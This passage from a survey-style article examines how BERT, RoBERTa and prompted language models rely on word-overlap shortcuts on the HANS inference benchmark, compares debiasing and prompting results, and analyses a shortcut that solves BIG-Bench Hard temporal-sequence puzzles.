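A final test used comparison sentences from a 2018 dataset by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues. In one pair, the premise is that an arrogant cat is not more nasty than a dog with glasses, and the hypothesis reverses the comparison. On short non-entailed pairs of this kind, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

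### A hundred runs of the same model

These results come from single training runs, and some depended on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the random starting values of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

The hundred models behaved almost identically on MNLI. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All hundred mislabeled the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs. In one of these pairs, a man leaves one horse behind and borrows another from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the horses' names, much like a HANS item.

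On HANS, the same models differed enormously on one part, the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs:

| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Objects joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1% |
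| All subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| All constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% |

BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects in the first experiment was therefore low by chance, although the average across runs is still only 19%. But BERT fails on passives and on the subsequence part in every run. Because scores vary so much between runs, a new training method that raises the overlap score from 20% to 40% in one run may have had no effect.

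McCoy and colleagues offer an explanation. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on the training data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which every point is a different setting of the weights, and training goes downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley. If matching words works about as well on MNLI as using grammar, the landscape will have valleys of about the same depth for models that match words and models that use grammar. Small chance differences at the start of training then determine which valley a model ends up in.

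Later work on the same hundred models supports this account. Two models are in the same basin if a path of low loss connects their weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that dividing the models by basin gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their scores on the lexical overlap part. One group used grammar with some success, while the other treated a sentence much like an unordered set of words. The finding links the two groups to different solutions of the training problem, but it doesn't show how to steer a model toward the better one.

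### Adding a few altered sentences

One way to favour the better solution is to add training pairs that contradict the overlap rule. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) did this in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* to compare two explanations of BERT's failure. BERT might lack the necessary grammar, in which case it would need many examples of each construction. Or it might have the grammar but not use it to judge entailment, in which case a few examples of one construction should also improve its answers on others.

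They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" the hypothesis, with the label non-entailment. Some of the labels were doubtful, since a buyer who met a seller was presumably also met by the seller. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT fifteen times with each set. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, but HANS scores changed a great deal:

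| Part of HANS | MNLI only | 101 pairs added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailed | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Constituent, non-entailed | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Lexical overlap, entailed | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, entailed | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent, entailed | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
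| All of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

With 405 added pairs, about a thousandth of MNLI, BERT got every swapped pair in HANS right. With 1,215, its accuracy also rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailed relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases, though the added pairs taught neither construction. Adding MNLI pairs with scrambled words and random labels had no such effect. Min and colleagues concluded that BERT mostly had the grammar already but had not connected it to the task.

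Passives were an exception, at 13% with the largest set, and Min and colleagues suspect that BERT's knowledge of them is weak. But BERT may also have learned partly to reject any hypothesis that reverses the nouns, because the nouns change places in the added non-entailment pairs. They also change places in correct pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT now accepted only 67% of these. It accepted 87% of incorrect pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the nouns stay in the same order.

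BERT must have learned more than a rule about reversed nouns. The banker comes before the tourists in both "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the false hypothesis "The banker called the tourists." The rule would not help there, yet accuracy on this subcase rose by 50 points. The extra pairs probably taught BERT both to use more grammar and to follow a new shortcut.

### Larger models and longer training

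A larger model can make much of this unnecessary. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained two sizes of BERT and of its successor RoBERTa on MNLI without any added pairs. They tested each after one pass through the training data and after six, using only the lexical overlap part of HANS. Each figure is the median of six runs:

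| Model | Passes | MNLI | Overlap, entailed | Overlap, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

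RoBERTa-large averaged 96% on this part of HANS after six passes. The small gains on MNLI barely reflected how much its behaviour had changed. Between the first pass and the sixth, RoBERTa-base improved by only 1.2 points on MNLI, while its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose by 67 points.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting the non-entailed score from the entailed one. By this measure, BERT-base also improved greatly with longer training, with its gap falling from 93.7 points to 18.5. But much of that drop came from getting more entailed pairs wrong, and its average over the two halves rose only from 50.5% to 52.8%. In the RoBERTa models, the entailed score hardly fell, so the gap shrank mainly because they got more non-entailed pairs right.

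Bandel and colleagues suspect that size helps because larger models learn better from rare cases, such as the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. They ranked 3,000 new sentences by probability and measured how well models not yet trained on MNLI predicted the words in them. On the improbable sentences, the large BERT and RoBERTa had 15% and 33% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the small ones. On the probable sentences, the differences were only 4% and 8%. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that models use the same ability to learn from exceptions in MNLI.

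### Product of experts

Instead of changing the data or using a larger model, researchers can change the training itself so that a known shortcut stops paying off. Such methods are called debiasing, and one of the best known is product of experts. It starts with a deliberately simple model that can use only the shortcut, for example by receiving nothing but the share of words that the two sentences have in common. During training, a program multiplies this model's probabilities by those of the main model and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

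p(*label*) ∝ p_main(*label*) × p_shortcut(*label*).

The training loss depends on this combined prediction. At test time, the simple model is gone and the main model answers alone.

Suppose there are only two labels and 90 of 100 high-overlap training pairs are entailments, so the simple model gives entailment a probability of 90% on all of them. If the main model still gives each label 50%, the combined prediction is 90% entailment. This is nearly right for the 90 entailed pairs, so each pushes the main model towards entailment with a strength of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. It is badly wrong for the 10 exceptions, so each pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9. The pushes cancel out, because 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. The main model therefore learns nothing from high overlap alone, and can reduce the loss further only by finding some other difference between the entailed pairs and the exceptions.

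Ordinary training has no simple model to account for the overlap, so every pair would push an undecided model with a strength of 0.5. The 90 entailed pairs would then outweigh the 10 exceptions.

Among the published results that Min and colleagues collected, a product-of-experts version of BERT scored 62%, 19% and 30% on the non-entailed lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, and at least 94% on the entailed pairs of each type. Learned-Mixin, a related method, scored 77%, 45% and 60% on the non-entailed pairs, but only 68% on the entailed lexical overlap pairs, which suggests that it partly overcorrected.

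### A comparison from 2026

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, compared several debiasing methods after checking which shortcuts the models use. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MNLI, written as small programs, such as "more than half of the words are shared". They kept ten that predicted a label. Another program then rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Removing word overlap lowered the predicted probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points on average.

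The rewritten pairs came from MNLI, which is ordinary text, so the strangeness of the HANS sentences can't explain the drop. But the drop is only an upper limit on the effect of overlap, because a rewrite often removed several patterns at once and could change other things too.

Ravuru and Srivastava then trained the base sizes of BERT and RoBERTa three times with each method. The weighted version of product of experts in this table also gives more weight to training pairs with a rare combination of pattern and label:

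| Model and training | Lexical overlap, non-entailed | Subsequence, non-entailed | Constituent, non-entailed | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 52.4% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| BERT, weighted product of experts | 55.5% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 65.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, weighted product of experts | 90.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 78.6% |

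Ordinary BERT did even worse here than the average of the hundred earlier runs, possibly because it was trained only briefly. Five passes through MNLI in batches of 1,024 pairs update the weights only about 1,900 times, and Bandel and colleagues found that the overlap rule was strongest early in training.

The weighted product of experts was the best method overall for both models, and it lowered BERT's MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. Its advantage over the plain version is unreliable, because BERT's overlap scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points across the three runs with either method. LEACE, which erases the patterns from a model's internal representations, did better on the subsequence pairs, where it brought BERT to 35.8%. But it also reduced BERT's accuracy on entailed pairs to 72% and lowered its MNLI score by about 15 points.

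Choosing a better model helped more than any of these methods. RoBERTa with ordinary training outscored BERT with the weighted product of experts on all three non-entailed parts. But even the best version of RoBERTa got about 60% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs wrong.

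## HANS scores of prompted language models

BERT and RoBERTa learned the task from hundreds of thousands of MNLI pairs, so McCoy and colleagues could search that data for the cause of BERT's errors. A prompted model gets no such training and has to work out the task from a short instruction. The instruction in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, for example, asks whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise and requests a "Yes" or a "No".

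A wrong answer then has more possible causes. The model may match words, as BERT did. It may be biased towards one answer word regardless of the sentences, so that a model leaning towards "Yes" accepts most HANS pairs without comparing any words. It may follow the solved examples in its prompt, for instance if most of them are entailments. Or it may treat the task as judging whether the hypothesis sounds plausible. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "instinctive" shortcuts, which a model already has, from "acquired" ones, which it picks up from the examples.

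### What the two halves of HANS can separate

Let *h* be the share of entailed pairs that a model accepts as entailed, and *f* the share of non-entailed pairs that it accepts. The two halves of HANS are the same size, so the overall score is

(*h* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = ½ + (*h* − *f*) / 2.

The score therefore depends only on the gap between *h* and *f*. A model that always gives the same answer, or guesses because it has misread the task, has no gap and scores 50%. The values of *h* and *f* then show which answer it gives more often. If both are near 100%, it accepts nearly everything.

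This comparison can't separate a preference for "entailed" from the lexical overlap heuristic, because every HANS pair overlaps completely and both produce the same answers. A tester also needs pairs with less overlap, such as those in MNLI. On those pairs, a model that simply prefers "entailed" would still choose it, while a model that relies on matching words would often not.

Comparing the three parts of HANS also helps somewhat to distinguish a plain preference from the subsequence heuristic. A plain preference should be about equally strong in all three parts, whereas a model that follows the heuristic should accept fewer pairs in the lexical overlap part.

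### Megatron-Turing NLG in 2022

Microsoft and NVIDIA ran an early test of this kind on Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, turned each HANS pair into a question with the answers "True" and "False". They knew of no earlier HANS scores for prompted models, so they also ran GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters:

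| Model | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.8% | 49.9% | 49.8% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 51.6% | 60.0% | 73.2% |

The examples always came from a different HANS subcase than the test pair, so the model could not copy the answer from a similar sentence.

Without examples, the model assigned an average of only 70% of its probability to "True" and "False" combined, and the rest went to words that were not answers. Two examples raised this share to 100% and reduced a strong preference for one of the two answers, so part of the improvement had little to do with grammar.

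The examples' labels also affected accuracy, which rose from 70.2% to 73% when both examples in a two-example prompt were entailments. Two entailments can hardly convey more about grammar than one example of each label, so they probably helped by offsetting the model's bias toward non-entailment. Smith and colleagues also moved the cut-off between the answers, which is like counting a pair as non-entailed once the probability of that answer reaches 40% instead of 50%. Together with more examples, this raised accuracy to 78.6%.

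However, moving the cut-off can hide the shortcut that HANS is meant to detect. If complete overlap pushes every pair towards "entailed" by the same amount, a new cut-off cancels that push. The 78.6% therefore measures how well the model could distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs, but not how it would normally answer.

Smith and colleagues also published scores for all thirty subcases, using 32 examples and a similar correction. Averaged over the five subcases in each group, they are:

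| Part of HANS | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

The model accepted about 33% of all lexical overlap pairs but 62% of the subsequence pairs. A constant preference for one answer would not produce this difference, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the model relied partly on the heuristics. The model also used grammar, since on passives it rejected 95% of the false hypotheses and accepted 75% of the true ones, whereas BERT had accepted every false one.

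The model did worst on garden-path sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", with 26% correct. Given sentences like "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", it accepted conclusions like "The secretaries saw the actors" only 46% of the time, although both a person and a word-matching program would accept them.

When Smith and colleagues allowed examples from the same subcase as the test pair in the prompt, accuracy rose as they added more examples. They concluded that prompting alone does not prevent a model from depending on examples that resemble the test.

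### Shortcut Suite in 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight chat models on Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic, split equally between the labels, and 3,000 MNLI pairs for comparison. They used four prompt styles, with or without three solved examples and with or without chain of thought.

These are the results without examples or chain of thought. In each HANS column, accuracy on entailed pairs comes first and accuracy on non-entailed pairs second:

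| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% | 56.7% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% | 54.3% |
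| LLaMA2-7B | 76.9% / 40.0% | 72.8% / 46.4% | 60.6% / 25.4% | 42.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% | 49.4% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 75.4% / 41.7% | 82.4% / 25.5% | 79.4% / 14.6% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 scored 100%, 73.5% and 80% on the non-entailed pairs, whereas the MNLI-trained BERT that Ravuru and Srivastava tested always scored below 10%. Almost all of GPT-4's errors on these pairs occurred when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise.

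LLaMA2-13B is the clearest case of the subsequence heuristic. It accepted nearly every subsequence and constituent pair, true or false, but rejected 42% of the false lexical overlap pairs. It also scored 54% on MNLI, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%.

Three solved examples from MNLI made some models much worse at rejecting non-entailed pairs. LLaMA2-70B's accuracy fell to 3.6%, 3.1% and 1.6% on the three non-entailed parts, while it accepted at least 99.6% of the entailed pairs. Its average over all six groups fell only from 56% to 51%, because it had barely distinguished true hypotheses from false ones without the examples. Its MNLI score stayed at 58%, so it had not begun to answer "entailment" to everything. ChatGLM3-6B probably had, since with examples it accepted every HANS pair and scored 35.6% on MNLI, close to the 33% of a constant answer.

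One possible reason for the change is the choice of examples. Yuan and colleagues drew the three at random, and three random pairs include all three labels only about 22% of the time. The examples also came from MNLI, where high overlap usually does mean entailment. To test the effect of their source, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo examples from HANS as well:

| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
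|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| From MNLI | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| From HANS | 86.3% / 90.3% | 81.7% / 56.3% | 82.3% / 35.0% |

Their conclusion that even the HANS examples left the model worse off than no examples holds only for the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs. Averaged over both labels, the HANS examples raised accuracy from 77% to 88% on lexical overlap, from 58% to 69% on subsequence and from 54% to 59% on constituent pairs. The MNLI examples left the subsequence and constituent averages almost unchanged, so on those pairs they mainly made the model predict "entailment" more often.

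Shortcut Suite also tests a shortcut that HANS leaves out, which is associating negation with contradiction. Yuan and colleagues added phrases like "and green is not red" to the MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't affect whether they follow from the premises. GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3% and it answered "contradiction" more often, so a model that does well on HANS can evidently still be misled by irrelevant negation.

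### Model size and chain of thought

Yuan and colleagues report that larger models use shortcuts more when they answer without chain of thought, but their results support this only for some prompts. With examples in the prompt, LLaMA2 scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell as model size increased, from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6%. Without examples, LLaMA2-70B scored higher than LLaMA2-7B on all three non-entailed parts. Results for the newer LLaMA3 models were mixed. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 8-billion one on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs (96.8% against 89.2%) but much lower on the constituent pairs (11.1% against 40.1%).

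Song and colleagues cite several other studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. They suggest that larger models are better at learning from the examples in a prompt, and so also learn any shortcuts in them. This would explain the LLaMA2 results with examples. It also fits Bandel and colleagues' finding that larger models rely less on overlap after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on MNLI exposes a model to rare exceptions to the overlap shortcut that three examples will almost never contain.

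The paper's other main claim is that chain of thought notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. Two of the models show why accuracy on non-entailed pairs is not enough to establish this:

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 94.0% / 100.0% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% | 90.6% |
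| LLaMA2-13B, answer only | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA2-13B, chain of thought | 59.7% / 74.6% | 52.5% / 56.8% | 53.9% / 41.7% | 56.5% |

LLaMA2-13B's rise from 0.8% to 41.7%, which Yuan and colleagues cite as a gain of 40.9 points, came with a 42-point fall in accuracy on the entailed constituent pairs, so the model only rejected entailment more often. GPT-4 did improve on the constituent pairs, where the answer often depends on one word such as "unless", but it fell from 73.5% to 61.3% on the subsequence pairs, and the two changes cancel out. Among the other models, chain of thought raised Mistral-7B's average by 7 points and lowered Gemini-Pro's by 4.

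One published response suggests how writing out steps can lead a model to a wrong answer. Given the premise "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor," the model listed as a fact that the judge knew the lawyer, and its wrong answer followed from that. Errors of this kind could account for GPT-4's whole decline, since each subcase makes up a fifth of the non-entailed subsequence pairs.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

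*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on HANS with and without meaning graphs, diagrams that record who did what to whom in a sentence. A program produced the graphs, which the prompt included as text. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 82% from the sentences alone, 87% from sentences and graphs together, and 70% from the graphs alone.

The paper attributes the five-point gain to the model answering "No" more readily, because the graphs make small differences between sentences more visible. GPT-4o gave 1,759 more "No" answers on HANS when it had both the sentences and the graphs. Since about 1,500 more of its answers were correct overall, it must have given about 1,630 more correct "No" answers and 130 fewer correct "Yes" answers. Accuracy thus rose by about 11 points on the non-entailed half and fell by about one on the entailed half.

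Most of the extra "No" answers on HANS were therefore correct. On MNLI, the graphs added 2,274 "No" answers and accuracy fell from 91% to 75%, so most of those were wrong. This supports the paper's explanation that the graphs mainly push the model towards "No", which happens to help on HANS, where the model's usual mistake is answering "Yes".

Honda and Oka (2025) tested more models in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, with eight SNLI pairs as examples. In their own method, each example also includes a reason for every possible label, and the model writes the same kind of reasons for the new pair before it chooses a label.

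| Model | Eight examples | Eight examples with reasons for every label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 85.4% |

Each score is an average over four sets of examples, with up to 500 test pairs per set. The standard deviation between sets was 1 to 4 points, so the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro may be due to chance, but the 12-point gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash is too large for that. Honda and Oka give only overall HANS scores, so this larger gain could come from better reasoning or from a better balance between the two answers.

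Most of these scores are above the 76% of McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers, and all are below the 97% of their three linguists. The prompt also affects the score. GPT-4o scored 82% with one prompt and 88% with another.

Small models can still score close to the 50% expected by chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 1B with examples in the prompt. Amplifying several of the model's attention heads by half raised the score to 54.9%. Attention heads pass information between words, and the ones chosen help connect a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence, as in "the banker who the tourists saw". The increase suggests that the model makes too little use of its grammatical knowledge, though the effect is small.

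Some small models also still favor one answer. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several on newly generated inference problems, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same label to nearly every input. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the same instructions reliably.

A search found no published HANS score for the leading models of 2026. Developers seldom report such tests. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) could name only GPT-3 as a major language model whose release paper included an NLI benchmark, although the Megatron-Turing paper had also included HANS. The newest models probably do better than GPT-4o, but these results don't show by how much, or whether the newest models still make mistakes on the subsequence pairs.

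### Removing the nouns or the verbs

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a related test on eight newer language models in November 2026. The test removes words that a person would need to answer correctly and checks whether the model still gets the answer right. They used MNLI, Adversarial NLI and other datasets, but not HANS.

Removing words makes many models favour one answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs, compared with 52% normally. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated a centred accuracy wherever they had the models' answer scores. They subtracted each label's average score over all the pairs from its score on each pair, then took the label with the highest remainder. Suppose a model's average scores are 60 for entailment, 25 for neutral and 15 for contradiction, and one pair gets 55, 35 and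 10. Entailment scores highest, but subtracting the averages leaves −5, +10 and −5, so the corrected answer is neutral.

They then measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = 100 × (accuracy after removal − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

By this measure DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its advantage on MNLI without nouns. Uncorrected accuracy would have given 22%, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the shift towards one answer. These are the results for some of the models:

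| Model | MNLI, no nouns | MNLI, no verbs | Adversarial NLI, no nouns | Adversarial NLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 79% | 19% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 74% | 29% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 71% | 26% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 64% | 25% | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 60% | 38% | 68% |

Grok 4.7 was the only one of the eight models that reasoned before answering. It was also the only one that kept nearly as much of its score on Adversarial NLI as on MNLI when nouns were removed. Its scores are uncorrected and come from 400 items per task.

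A model could keep its advantage on MNLI because it had memorized the pairs or because clues remained in the other words. To find out which, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, mostly from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in the style of MNLI and some with instructions to avoid known clues such as negation. Volunteers checked the labels.

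With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the pairs without clues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of it on the pairs without clues. The models could not have memorized the new pairs, so this is good evidence that the clues matter.

The models could also do without the clues, scoring 93–98% on complete pairs written to avoid them. But those pairs did not have the complete word overlap of HANS, so the result doesn't show that the models would resist the overlap rule. Centred accuracy on HANS alone could not settle this either because, like a moved cut-off, it would remove any push towards "entailed" that all the pairs share. A tester would have to calculate the averages on pairs with varying overlap.

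### Contamination and new templates

HANS has been public since 2019, so any recent model may have been trained on its pairs and labels. This contamination could raise a model's score without improving its reasoning.

Madaan and colleagues searched for HANS material in the text they used to train two models. They measured how much of each test item lay in a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occurred in the training text, and found little or no HANS material. But the result applies only to their own training text, and the method is poorly suited to HANS. "The doctors visited the lawyer" is shorter than eight tokens, so it could match only if neighbouring text was included, and that text may differ in another copy of the file.

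GPT-4's scores are also evidence against simple memorization. A model that had memorized the file should do about equally well on all three parts, but GPT-4 got 100% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and 73.5% on the subsequence pairs. It is harder to rule out that GPT-4 had learned the patterns. BERT reached 100% on HANS after training on 30,000 other pairs from the same subcases, so a model could benefit from labelled HANS pairs without remembering specific ones.

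New pairs would help separate these possibilities. A tester could first keep the HANS templates but replace the doctors and lawyers with, say, plumbers and violinists. If a model's score fell sharply, the model had probably memorized sentences. If the score stayed the same, the model might still have learned the templates, and the tester would need new sentence patterns with complete overlap.

A lower score on new patterns could just mean that they are harder, so people would have to answer them too, and each pattern would need an entailed counterpart with similar grammar. Adding pairs whose premise and hypothesis share few words would also show whether a model that accepts too many hypotheses is matching words or tends to answer "Yes" regardless.

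## Temporal-sequence puzzles: finding the free time

Every temporal-sequence puzzle has the same parts as the one about Emily and the museum: the time a person woke up, several sightings of that person elsewhere, and the closing time of the place they visited. The solver has to choose which of four intervals the visit could have taken place in. The instruction above the puzzles is "Answer questions about which times certain events could have occurred."

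The length of the day varies between puzzles. Emily wakes at 1pm, six hours before the museum closes. In a puzzle from *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024), a paper that compares ways of improving prompts automatically, James wakes at 5am and the swimming pool closes at 10pm, so there are 17 hours to account for.

The solver also has to assume that nobody goes anywhere before waking up and that a person seen in one place for two hours stayed there the whole time. The puzzle gives only a closing time for the pool or museum, so the solver has to assume it is open from early morning. Travel also takes no time, so a person can leave the airport at 10am and be in the pool at 10am.

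### Working out the answer

The direct method is to start with the whole period between waking and closing and take away the sightings. If *w* is the waking time, *c* the closing time, and each sighting runs from *s* to *e*, then

free time = [*w*, *c*] − ([*s*₁, *e*₁] ∪ [*s*₂, *e*₂] ∪ … ∪ [*s*ₙ, *e*ₙ]).

Suppose someone woke at 6am and went to a shop that closes at 4pm. Witnesses saw them elsewhere from 6am to 9am, 9am to 11am and 1pm to 4pm. This leaves only 11am to 1pm, so they must have gone to the shop then. The one difficulty in the arithmetic is that 1pm comes after 11am although 1 is the smaller number.

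A solver can also test each option in turn. An option from *a* to *b* is possible if *a* is no earlier than *w*, *b* is no later than *c*, and, for every sighting, the option either ends by the time the sighting starts (*b* ≤ *s*) or starts once the sighting has ended (*a* ≥ *e*). The option "9am to 11am" fails because it coincides with the second sighting.

*Auto-Instruct* (2023), a study in which language models write task instructions, includes an instruction that applies the first method to Emily's puzzle.

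The layout of the puzzles can make them even easier. Emily's sightings are in chronological order, and each begins when the previous one ended. The only gap is at the top of the list, between 1pm, when she wakes, and 2pm, when the first sighting begins. A solver could therefore find the free time just by reading down the list and checking whether each start time matches the time before it. This works for a list in this order but would fail if the sightings overlapped or came in a random order.

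### A rule that ignores time

In the shop example, suppose the three wrong options are 6am to 9am, 9am to 11am and 1pm to 4pm. All three are sightings, so they appear in the text. The right answer, 11am to 1pm, is the only option that does not. A solver could pick it by choosing the interval that is not in the text, without knowing that 9am comes before 11am.

Three published puzzles are complete enough to try this rule on by hand. Paranjape, Lundberg and colleagues (2023), in *ART*, print one in which Tiffany went to a swimming pool. *Auto-Instruct* has one in which Jason went to the movies. The third, about Michael and a football field, is in *Orca* (2023), which describes how to train a smaller model on explanations written by GPT-4. None of these papers discusses the rule, and the comparison below is a fresh one:

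| Puzzle | Waking to closing | Wrong options | Right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiffany | 6am to 8pm | 6am–10am, 12pm–5pm, 6pm–8pm | 10am–12pm |
| Jason | 10am to 10pm | 10am–3pm, 6pm–7pm, 7pm–10pm | 3pm–6pm |
| Michael | 10am to 8pm | 12pm–2pm, 2pm–4pm, 4pm–8pm | 10am–12pm |

All nine wrong options are sightings, and none of the three right ones is, so the rule solves all three puzzles. (Michael's fourth option is an inference from the printed answer, which rejects the other three by letter and gives 10am to 12pm as the only time left.)

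Three puzzles are weak evidence that the rule works across the whole set. If it worked on only 37% of the set, three puzzles drawn at random would still all fit it about one time in twenty. These three were used because they are in print in full, so they are not a random sample. A short program could settle the matter by running the rule on all 250 questions in the BBH file.

Paranjape and colleagues, by contrast, observe that choices "not in the input" are often incorrect in this task, and that a model may learn from solved examples to ignore them. If they mean whole intervals, this doesn't fit the puzzle they print, in which the correct answer is the only option missing from the text. They may instead mean options that contain a clock time found nowhere in the text. In a puzzle with such an option, the rule of choosing the interval that the text doesn't name would leave two candidates.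 The rule would still work if it also required the interval's start and end times to appear in the text, as they do for the correct answers in the Tiffany, Jason and Michael puzzles.

Better wrong options would defeat the rule. In the shop example, a puzzle writer could replace "9am to 11am" with "10am to noon". The text names neither "10am to noon" nor "11am to 1pm", so the solver has to notice that someone saw the person elsewhere between 10am and 11am. But the longer rule would still find the answer, because neither 10am nor noon occurs in the text. "9am to 1pm" would work better, because both of its times occur in the text but the interval does not. It also overlaps with a sighting, so a solver would have to compare times to reject it.

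A tester could run a model on the original puzzles and on the same puzzles with altered options. A model that rules out the times when the person was seen should do about equally well on both sets, whereas one that looks for an interval the puzzle doesn't mention should do much worse on the altered set. HANS tests for reliance on word overlap in the same way.

Two published errors suggest that models sometimes don't use the rule, even though it would work. In the Tiffany puzzle, the model's answer cited her evening at the library as the reason she could not have gone swimming between 10am and noon. This doesn't follow, and it rejects the one option that the rule would have led to.

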